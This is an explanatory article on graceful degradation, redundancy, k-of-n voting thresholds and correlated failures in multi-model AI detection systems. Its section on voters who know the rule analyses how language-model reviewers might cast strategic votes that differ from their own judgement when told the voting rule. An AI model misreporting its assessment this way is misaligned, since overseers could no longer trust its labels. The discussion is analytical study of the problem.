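# Graceful degradation in multi-model AI systems: redundancy, voting thresholds and human fallback

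## What is graceful degradation in a system of several AI models?

Graceful degradation is the ability of a system to lose performance in planned steps when parts of it fail, while keeping its most important functions. For example, a building on emergency power degrades gracefully if it dims its lights and slows its lifts. The idea comes from computer and vehicle engineering. Designers now apply it to AI systems that give several models the same task, combine their outputs by a vote, and pass cases to people when the models disagree or fail. Many of these systems screen for rare harmful items, such as fraudulent payments or malicious network traffic.

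Any model in a multi-model system will sometimes be wrong or unavailable. A system designed to degrade gracefully should lose only some accuracy or speed when one model fails in either way. How well a real system does this depends a good deal on whether its models fail on different cases, and the designer cannot assume that they do.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. Suppose there is a bug in the code that converts currencies before a payment reaches a fraud model.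 The bug is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When a payment in the affected currency arrives, the code stores the wrong amount in memory, which is an error. If the model then passes a fraudulent payment as harmless, the model has failed.

The same terms apply one level up, where a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. That system may or may not fail in turn. If two other models flag the payment and outvote the one that missed it, the system still stops the fraud.

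*Fault tolerance* means avoiding failures in the presence of faults. In its purest form, masking, the redundant parts compensate so completely for the faulty one that the output does not change. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. A panel of three models that has been running on two for a month appears to work normally until a second model fails. A system that masks faults therefore also needs to detect and report them.

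In graceful degradation, designers assume that the system's output will get worse and decide beforehand how. After a partial failure, the system enters a *degraded mode*, a reduced way of operating such as slow or emergency service, and notifies its users of the change.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) divides the outcomes of a fault more finely, according to whether the system is still in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well. A *fail-operational* system carries on with at least its normal performance. A *fail-degraded* system degrades gracefully, carrying on safely but below normal performance, like a combustion engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A *fail-safe* system stops providing its function and moves to a defined condition in which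 it poses no unreasonable risk.

One of their examples is an electronic steering system with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, a mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so that motor on its own is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only some of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Each label therefore applies to a specific system under a specific combination of faults, and a product labelled without specifying those faults may still fail badly under a different combination.

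The safe state also depends on where the system is used. A screening system that stops working could hold every event until someone repairs the system, or let every event through. Holding everything is tolerable when the events are software uploads, but could be disastrous when they are emergency calls.

These terms are not used consistently. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors count degraded operation as fail-operational, and Avižienis and colleagues reserve "fail-safe" for a system whose failures are all minor. In vehicle engineering, "fail-safe" usually means stopping in a safe state, as above.

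### Redundancy, diversity and the vote

*Redundancy* means having more components than a task needs when all of them work. If two components give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. For the same reason, sailors were traditionally advised to take one marine chronometer to sea or three, but never two. With three components, a voter can take the answer that two of them share and discard the other.

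This works as long as no more than one component is wrong at a time. If the answers are yes-or-no labels, two wrong components must give the same label, so they outvote the correct one. With many possible answers, two wrong components may well disagree with each other, which leaves no majority but shows that something is wrong.

Engineers call the three-way arrangement *triple modular redundancy*. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO used it in the 1950s. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credited the concept to the mathematician John von Neumann and worked out how much it gains. Let R be the probability that one module works for the required time, and suppose that modules fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability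 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

3R² − 2R³.

With R = 0.99 this comes to about 0.9997, so the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. At R = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and below that it makes the system less reliable than a single module. For example, if each module works 40% of the time, the system works 35% of the time.

Redundancy thus helps when parts are already reliable, and its effect depends on where in the system the designer applies it. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which it has a 37% chance of doing. By their formula, triplicating the whole machine would cut that chance to about 31%. Dividing the machine into 67 modules and triplicating each one, with voting circuits in between, would raise the chance to 95%, at 3.2 times the original size. They also triplicated the voting circuits, so that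 the failure of one would not necessarily bring down the computer.

Triplication protects against random hardware failures but not against design mistakes, because three copies of a program contain the same bug and fail on the same input. The remedy is *diversity*, meaning differences between redundant components that are intended to make them fail on different cases. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced *N-version programming*, in which teams that have no contact with each other write the same program from one specification, using different algorithms and programming languages. The versions run side by side, and at agreed points a decision rule, often a simple majority, compares their results and picks the output.

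N-version programming began with the conjecture that independent development would make identical faults in two versions rare. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and it did not hold up well. Writing N versions also costs roughly N times as much as writing one, so interest stayed mostly within safety-critical fields such as flight control. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

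### One event's path through the system

A multi-model AI system keeps most of this structure. Each event, such as a network connection, goes to several *detectors*, models that each label it as a threat or as harmless, ideally without seeing each other's answers. The *voter* combines these labels into one decision using a *k-of-n rule*, which raises the alarm if at least k of the n detectors label the event a threat. With three detectors, 1-of-3 is the *any-vote rule*, 2-of-3 is the majority rule, and 3-of-3 is the *unanimity rule*. The choice of k controls how many threats the system misses and how many harmless events set off an alarm.

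If the vote is clear, the system blocks the connection or lets it pass without human input. If the detectors disagree, the system can queue the event for a human operator, which is a form of *escalation*. The *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly lets the system take the majority decision or accept only a unanimous result, and lets an operator review the outputs and decide.

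In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a redundant system of three AI models that read hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. The system votes on each statement separately, so if one model omits one hazard and a second model omits another, each hazard still gets two votes and stays in the output. Voting protected the system against its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best model working alone.

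Their analysis also covers the part that the simple formula leaves out. If V is the probability that the voter fails and F the probability that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

V + (1 − V)F.

The system fails at least as often as its voter does, however good the models become. This matters little for yes-or-no labels, because a program that counts three votes rarely fails. A voter that has to judge whether three paragraphs mean the same thing is more likely to fail, and may well be a model itself. Escalation sends disputed cases to a reviewer instead, but Tunctürk and colleagues note that the reviewer then enters the calculation as another component with its own failure probability.

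All of this presumes that every part is running. When one is not, the system drops into a degraded mode that its designers have defined and tested in advance. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes such a chain in the control software of a solar telescope, built for remote stations with unreliable network connections:

- Level 0: AI agents work with a large language model over the network.
- Level 1: without the network, the agents that interpret the data produce plain summaries in under a tenth of a second, with no language model involved. Decisions are meant to pass to a smaller model on a local machine, though the developers had not yet benchmarked this step.
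- Level 2: if the local model fails too, the telescope's original rule-based program takes over.
- Level 3: a person makes the observations manually.

A monitoring component repeatedly tests whether the remote model responds. Three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, move the system down to Level 1 within a minute, and a single successful call restores Level 0. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, recommends a similar ladder for systems in finance and medicine, from full automation to fixed rules to human supervision. Those systems also step down when the model's confidence drops, even if nothing has stopped working.

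### What changes when the components are learned models

The telescope's monitor detects when a model fails to respond, but not when it promptly returns a wrong answer, so separate safety layers in the software check every command before the telescope carries it out. A computer module of 1962 could also give wrong outputs when a component broke, and an engineer could find and replace that component. But a learned model can be wrong even when nothing has broken. For example, a detector that catches 90% of threats misses the other 10% while working as designed.

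A system can also get worse without any outward sign. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this *silent degradation*. The inputs shift, or a supplier changes the underlying model, and the outputs keep arriving on time and in the expected format while fewer and fewer of them are correct. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application within its time limit and every availability measure looks normal, but the scores become less accurate for the new customers. Detecting this requires monitoring the distribution of the inputs and the accuracy of the outputs, and deciding beforehand how much inaccuracy counts as a failure. Without that threshold, the system has no trigger for entering a degraded mode, even if its designers have prepared one.

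Learned models also differ from conventional programs in their specification, the statement of what the component should do. Programmers can check a conventional program against a written document. A learned model's specification is partly its training data, because the model learns what counts as a threat from examples that people labelled as threats. If a kind of attack is missing from those examples or mislabelled, the model can reproduce its data faithfully and still be useless against that attack. This is close to what Avižienis and colleagues called a specification fault, where a system does what its specification requires but the result is unacceptable. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

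Specification faults are hard for any voting scheme to handle because redundant components can all inherit them. In N-version programming, the teams all worked from one document, so a mistake in it could reach every version. AI models can share faults in less visible ways. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that even agents built on different base models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*, and no majority vote can correct one that affects most of the panel.

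Learned models may also be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. This makes failures harder to investigate, since they may not recur, and it complicates testing. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each chemical to each model ten times because a single pass would have hidden the variation.

### A running example

In a small example, three detectors screen a million events, of which 1,000 are real threats and 999,000 are harmless. Each detector on its own has a *detection rate* of 90%, meaning it raises the alarm for 90% of real threats; the other 10% are *misses*. Each also has a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, meaning it raises the alarm for 5% of harmless events. Every detector labels every event, and the voter receives only the three labels.

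These round numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe an actual product. The simplest version of the example also assumes, as triple modular redundancy does, that components fail independently, which real models often don't. The rarity of threats is realistic, though. Harmless events outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so a false-alarm rate that looks low applies to 999,000 events, while the detection rate applies to only 1,000.

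## How does the voting threshold trade missed threats against false alarms?

Lowering k in a k-of-n rule catches more threats and sets off more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. If the detectors err independently, a designer can calculate both effects before building anything. Real models often make the same mistakes, so these calculations provide a baseline for judging a real panel rather than a forecast of its performance.

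### The k-of-n formulas

Let d be the detection rate of each detector and f its false-alarm rate, and suppose that an event is a real threat. The probability that i particular detectors vote for the alarm while the other n − i do not is dⁱ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) = n!/(i!(n − i)!) ways to choose those i detectors. The system raises the alarm if i is at least k, so its detection rate is

D = Σ C(n, i) dⁱ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

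For harmless events the reasoning is the same, with f in place of d:

F = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

The formulas require independence only in the sense that, among real threats, a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless events. Two good detectors can meet this condition and still agree far more often than chance across all events, because both tend to flag threats and pass harmless events.

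The sums simplify at the two extreme thresholds. Under the any-vote rule, the system misses a threat only if every detector misses it, so D = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ and F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the alarm needs all n votes, D = dⁿ and F = fⁿ. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) presents these as the OR and AND rules. It also covers detectors with different error rates, for which the product uses each detector's own rate.

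In the running example d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and n = 3. The majority rule detects a threat with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, and raises a false alarm with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. For a million events with 1,000 threats, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
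|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Any vote (1-of-3) | 99.9% | 14.26% | 1 | about 142,500 | 0.7% |
| Majority (2-of-3) | 97.2% | 0.725% | 28 | about 7,240 | 11.8% |
| Unanimity (3-of-3) | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 271 | about 125 | 85.4% |

Only the majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. The any-vote rule almost eliminates misses but nearly triples false alarms, and unanimity does the reverse.

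### Why rare threats make false alarms dominate

With 999 harmless events for every threat, even the majority rule produces more than seven false alarms for each threat it catches. Its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1% for at least half of its alarms to be real.

This happens because threats are rare, even though the detectors may be good. If one event in ten were a threat, 94% of the alarms from the same three detectors under the same majority rule would be real.

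For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor way to compare rules. The majority rule labels 99.3% of the million events correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would label 99.9% correctly while missing every threat.

### Unanimity to raise the alarm, or to clear the event?

How cautious a unanimity rule is depends on what the detectors must agree on. Suppose a company scans incoming files and admits a file only if all three detectors clear it. A single flag then stops the file, so this is the same as the any-vote rule. With the example's numbers, it admits 1 threat and stops about 142,500 harmless files. If the company instead blocks a file only when all three detectors flag it, it admits 271 threats and stops about 125 harmless files.

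If an alarm needs k of n votes, then n − k + 1 votes against it are enough to clear the event. With an odd number of detectors, a majority rule requires the same number of votes to raise the alarm as to clear the event, but with four detectors, if two votes raise the alarm, clearing the event takes three.

Criminal juries probably contribute to the confusion about unanimity. Requiring every juror's vote to convict protects innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go free. A designer who thinks of unanimity as the safe choice for a screening system may end up with the rule that misses the most threats.

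The technical literature has a similar but smaller source of confusion, because papers define the threshold differently. In *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (Rahaman and Khan, 2017), the alarm sounds at K votes or more, while in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2016), it sounds when the count exceeds k. With three detectors, setting the parameter to 1 gives the any-vote rule in the first paper and the majority rule in the second.

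### The best threshold

The best voting threshold k depends on how strong the evidence from k votes is, how common threats are, and how much harm missed threats and false alarms each cause.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing k votes if the event is a threat, divided by the probability of seeing k votes if it is harmless. The factor C(n, k) appears in both and cancels, leaving

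L(k) = (d/f)ᵏ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an event is a threat after k votes are the odds beforehand multiplied by L(k). Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each measured as the extra cost compared with deciding correctly. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent is higher, that is, if the probability of a threat times M exceeds the probability of a harmless event times A. Rearranging gives

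L(k) > (harmless events per threat) × (A/M).

In the example, each vote for the alarm multiplies the likelihood ratio L(k) by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and each vote against multiplies it by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. There are 999 harmless events per threat, so raising an alarm on k votes is better than staying silent if M/A, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, exceeds 999/L(k).

| Votes for the alarm | Likelihood ratio | Threats with this count | Harmless events with this count | An alarm pays if a miss costs more than |
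|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 1 | about 856,500 | 856,500 false alarms |
| 1 | 0.199 | 27 | about 135,200 | 5,009 false alarms |
| 2 | 34.1 | 243 | about 7,120 | 29 false alarms |
| 3 | 5,832 | 729 | about 125 | 0.17 false alarms |

The last column also follows from the counts. Moving from unanimity to the majority rule catches 243 more threats but adds about 7,120 false alarms, or 29 for each extra threat. Moving from the majority rule to the any-vote rule catches another 27 threats but adds about 5,009 false alarms for each one.

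So unanimity is best if a miss is worth fewer than 29 false alarms, the majority rule is best between 29 and 5,009, and the any-vote rule is best above that. If a miss is worth 1,000 false alarms, for instance, the majority rule's errors are equivalent to about 35,000 false alarms, compared with 143,000 for the any-vote rule and 271,000 for unanimity.

These ranges are wide because each additional vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 171. Wide ranges help because, as Kallas notes, it is difficult and sometimes impossible to say how harmful each type of error is. A designer who can only say that a miss is as bad as 100 to 2,000 false alarms still knows which rule to use. The best rule does change if the odds or the relative harm of the errors shifts far enough.

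Three detectors can produce eight patterns of votes, and a rule could raise an alarm for any set of these patterns, which makes 256 possible rules. Rahaman and Khan show why the best rule is a simple threshold on the number of votes when the detectors are identical and independent. All patterns with the same number of votes have the same likelihood ratio, and since d is greater than f, the ratio rises with each vote. If k votes justify an alarm, so do k + 1. For detectors with correlated errors, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes choosing the k with the lowest loss using vote patterns fitted to data separately for each true state of the item, instead of using the binomial formulas.

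Counting votes is no longer always the best rule when there is a hard limit on false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson approach sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then maximises detection within that limit. Rahaman and Khan show that choosing a voting rule this way is a form of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Each pattern of votes is an item, its weight is the number of false alarms it adds, and its value is the number of threats it catches.

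Suppose the people checking alarms can handle at most 5,000 false ones. The majority rule produces about 7,240, so unanimity is the only counting rule that fits, and it catches 729 threats. A rule that raises the alarm when detector A and at least one of B and C vote for it produces about 4,870 false alarms and catches 891 threats. The three detectors are equally good, and this rule favors A only to use nearly all of the false alarms allowed.

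A designer who doesn't know how common threats are can use the *minimax* approach, analysed by Gül and Zoubir, which minimises the error rate under the least favourable odds of a threat. If both errors are equally serious, the worst case for each rule in the example is the larger of its two error rates: 14.26% for any-vote, 2.8% for majority and 27.1% for unanimity. The majority rule is therefore the safest of the three. Minimax ignores how common threats are, which is a drawback if the designer knows they are rare.

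### Detectors of unequal reliability

Counting gives every vote equal weight. In 1986, Chair and Varshney derived a rule for combining votes from detectors that differ in accuracy. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that this rule is optimal for yes-or-no votes if the detectors err independently and the designer knows each one's error rates. Each vote for the alarm adds ln(d/f) to a total, using that detector's own d and f. Each vote against adds ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful detector. The system raises the alarm if the total exceeds the logarithm of the cost-and-odds threshold. This is the same likelihood-ratio test, written in logarithms so that terms are added instead of multiplied, and for identical detectors it becomes a k-of-n rule.

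Suppose detector A is much better than in the basic example, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while B and C stay at 90% and 5%. A now adds 6.9 to the total if it votes for the alarm and subtracts 4.6 if it votes against. B and C each add 2.9 or subtract 2.3. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold for the total is almost zero. The best rule then raises the alarm if A votes for it, or if B and C both do.

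This rule misses about 2 threats and produces about 3,500 false alarms, a combined loss equivalent to about 5,400 false alarms. Detector A alone would miss 10 threats, with a combined loss of about 11,000. An equal vote under the majority rule would miss about 12, with a combined loss of about 14,400, which is worse than using the best detector alone. Unequal reliability may therefore be one reason an equal vote can fail to beat the strongest model, as in the chemical-hazard system of Tunctürk and colleagues.

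The weights are only as accurate as the error rates used to compute them. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2013), in *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability*, point out that a sensor's detection rate is generally hard to obtain because it depends on the features of an event that nobody has observed yet. Threat detectors have the same problem. A company can measure false alarms on millions of harmless events, but it may have few examples of real attacks and none of future ones. Plain counting ranks the vote patterns without using error rates. A designer with identical detectors needs only f to choose a k that keeps false alarms under a limit, since d doesn't appear in the formula for F.

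A weighted vote can also undo part of the benefit of having several detectors. If a miss is only 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal rule in this example is to follow detector A and ignore the other two. If a new kind of attack then cut A's detection rate to 50%, the weighted system would catch half of those attacks, while an equal majority vote would still catch 90%. The rule with the lowest expected loss under normal conditions therefore doesn't always degrade gracefully.

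Correlated errors make the weights even harder to set. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to handle them, but the extended rule needs the correlations among every subset of two or more detectors, with separate values for threats and harmless events. The number of correlations for each kind of event rises from four with three detectors to 1,013 with ten, far more than anyone could estimate from a few hundred known attacks.

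### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5, a score of 0.51 produces the same vote as a score of 0.99. Abdelkader and colleagues write that in sensor networks, combining the underlying measurements therefore generally detects more than combining the votes, but this requires sending more data.

Suppose each of the three original detectors marked its flags as confident or hesitant. Each gives confident flags to 60% of threats and 0.1% of harmless events, a likelihood ratio of 600, and hesitant flags to 30% of threats and 4.9% of harmless events, a ratio of about 6. The totals are 90% and 5%, so a voter that receives only yes or no gives every flag a ratio of 18 and ranks two hesitant flags above one confident flag. That ranking is wrong, because when the remaining detectors vote against, the combined ratio is about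 6.6 for one confident flag and about 3.9 for two hesitant flags.

*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) describes a system in which each sensor sends its decision along with one or more bits about the decision's quality. With these bits, the system performed comparably to one that had all the raw data. Sensor networks had limited bandwidth, but AI models running in the same data centre usually don't have this constraint, so there is less reason to discard their confidence scores. But the scores need checking against real outcomes, because a model that is confidently wrong does more damage in a weighted sum than in a plain count.

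Even with yes-or-no votes, a system can report the vote count along with its decision. Of the majority rule's roughly 8,200 alarms, 854 have three votes, and 85% of those are real threats. The other roughly 7,400 have two votes, and only 3.3% of those are real. A reviewer with limited time should start with the three-vote alarms.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct. The theorem has two conditions:

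- Independence: whether one voter is correct has no bearing on whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being correct, and p is greater than ½.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches 1. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of eleven 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Gül and Zoubir prove that adding one voter to an odd-sized panel, and breaking ties by a coin toss, brings no improvement, so a fourth detector in the running example would leave the majority's detection rate at 97.2%.

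Condorcet's version doesn't distinguish between misses and false alarms, which is a serious limitation when threats are rare. A detector that catches 40% of threats and flags 1% of harmless events is then correct about 99% of the time, so it easily passes the competence condition. But a majority of three such detectors catches only 35% of threats, and a majority of eleven only 25%. Later versions of the theorem avoid this by applying both conditions separately to each state of the world, so each juror must be right more often than wrong about guilty defendants and also about innocent ones.

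A different threshold would make these weak detectors useful. The proof that large groups approach certainty uses the law of large numbers, which implies that in a big panel, the share of members voting for the alarm will be close to 40% for threats and close to 1% for harmless events. As the panel grows, any threshold between those two values, such as 20%, separates threats from harmless events almost perfectly. Large numbers of independent detectors can therefore be useful even if each one misses most threats, as long as each flags threats more often than harmless events.

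Independence is the harder condition to meet, because voters that never communicate may still rely on the same misleading evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three AI classifiers to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. The classifiers shared an underlying model but received different inputs, and they were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier alone.

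A majority's reliability also depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A user who sees only the majority's answer would therefore trust a close vote too much.

### Voters who know the rule

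Condorcet assumed that voters simply report what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked what happens when jurors also think about how their vote will be used. They concluded that requiring unanimity to convict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that wrongful convictions may become more likely as the jury grows.

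Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. So a juror who privately leans towards innocence should reason that if their vote matters, everyone else thinks the defendant is guilty and is probably right. The juror then votes to convict.

Suppose the detectors in the running example are replaced by three human reviewers with the same error rates and the same goal, and a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms. Raising an alarm is then the better choice if the likelihood ratio is above 5. If an alarm needs all three votes and both colleagues have honestly flagged an event, flagging it is the better choice even for a reviewer who thinks it is harmless, because the ratio is 34.1 after counting that reviewer's doubt.

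But if everyone reasons this way, a flag is no longer strong evidence about the event. The reviewers settle into an equilibrium in which none of them can do better by changing strategy alone. With these numbers, each reviewer flags about 9% of the events they privately consider harmless. The team detects 75% of threats, slightly more than the 72.9% from honest voting, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.0125% to 0.23%, about 18 times as high. With twelve reviewers, each flags about two thirds of the events they consider harmless. Detection falls to 66% and the false-alarm rate climbs to almost 1%, so missed threats and false alarms are both more common than with three reviewers.

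The 2-of-3 majority rule gives these reviewers no such incentive. A reviewer's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and in that case the reviewer's own judgement should decide, so honest voting is the best strategy. The team then keeps its 97.2% detection rate.

Researchers dispute how far this counts against unanimity in general. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity isn't inherently an inferior rule. Unanimity puts all the weight on the jurors with the strongest evidence of innocence, so it can work well if such evidence, like an alibi on video, almost never turns up when the defendant is guilty. Coughlan objects in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that simple models leave out communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. A screening system that sends split votes to a human operator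 has something like a mistrial, because a lone dissenting vote no longer clears the event.

There is some evidence that people vote this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put volunteers in groups of three or six that faced a similar decision. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well.

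The argument applies to AI detectors only if the voting rule can influence their votes. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights produces the same label whether the system needs one vote or three. A language model could take the rule into account if its prompt states that an event will be blocked only if all three reviewers agree. So could models trained together and rewarded for the team's decision, since each model's output affects the reward only when it changes that decision. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can find and cast strategic votes. Its voters have competing preferences, as in an election, so it doesn't directly test reviewers with a shared goal.

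Human reviewers usually know the voting rule, and they may also flag events casually if they expect a colleague to object. A designer can weaken both effects by hiding the other votes until each reviewer has decided, and by scoring reviewers on their own labels instead of the team's result.

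## Do different AI models fail independently?

Different AI models usually don't fail independently. In experiments from 1986 to 2026, programs and models built separately failed on the same cases far more often than they would by chance. Voting among them can still remove many errors, but calculations that assume independent detectors overstate how many.

### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

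Knight and Leveson ran the first rigorous test in the 1980s. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads radar echoes and determines whether they come from a threat. They told the students not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

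Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The overlap in failures had little to do with where the students had been taught. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

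About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults they examined came from an unclear specification.

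Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion covered only one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but such systems could still be useful.

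### Some inputs are hard for everyone

How can people who never communicate make the same mistakes? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that needs no contact between them. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

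P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the models fail independently. The second, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but their results are correlated because they share the same conditions.

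The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of their hypothetical cases, no version fails on 99% of inputs, 10% of versions fail on the hardest inputs, and the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions fails about 100 times less often than a single version, while the independence formula predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions instead of the five that the formula predicts.

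Adding versions makes the vote less reliable on inputs where more than half of the population fails, just as triplicating a module makes a system less reliable when the module works less than half the time.

The theorem describes the average over all pairs that could be drawn, so a particular pair can still fail on completely different inputs. It also assumes that all the programs come from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theorem to programs developed by different methods and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

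Testing whether very reliable components fail independently is impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion runs, so testers would need 10 billion runs to expect even one joint failure.

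### The same experiment with coding agents

In a 1980s experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI systems that write and test code on their own. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each model for a version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-test screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

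Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That ratio of nearly four to one is smaller than the ratio of about ten to one in 1986, but it is still far too large to be chance.

Using different programming languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different coding tools didn't prevent such matches either.

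Most of the overlap came from one geometrical shortcut. Two of the conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the triangle is long and flat, a smaller circle often contains them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a separate problem with comparing angles, because the wording allowed two methods that give different results in borderline cases. The circle condition seems to have been difficult rather than badly specified, which is the kind of problem Eckhardt and Lee had in mind.

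Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples. The share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

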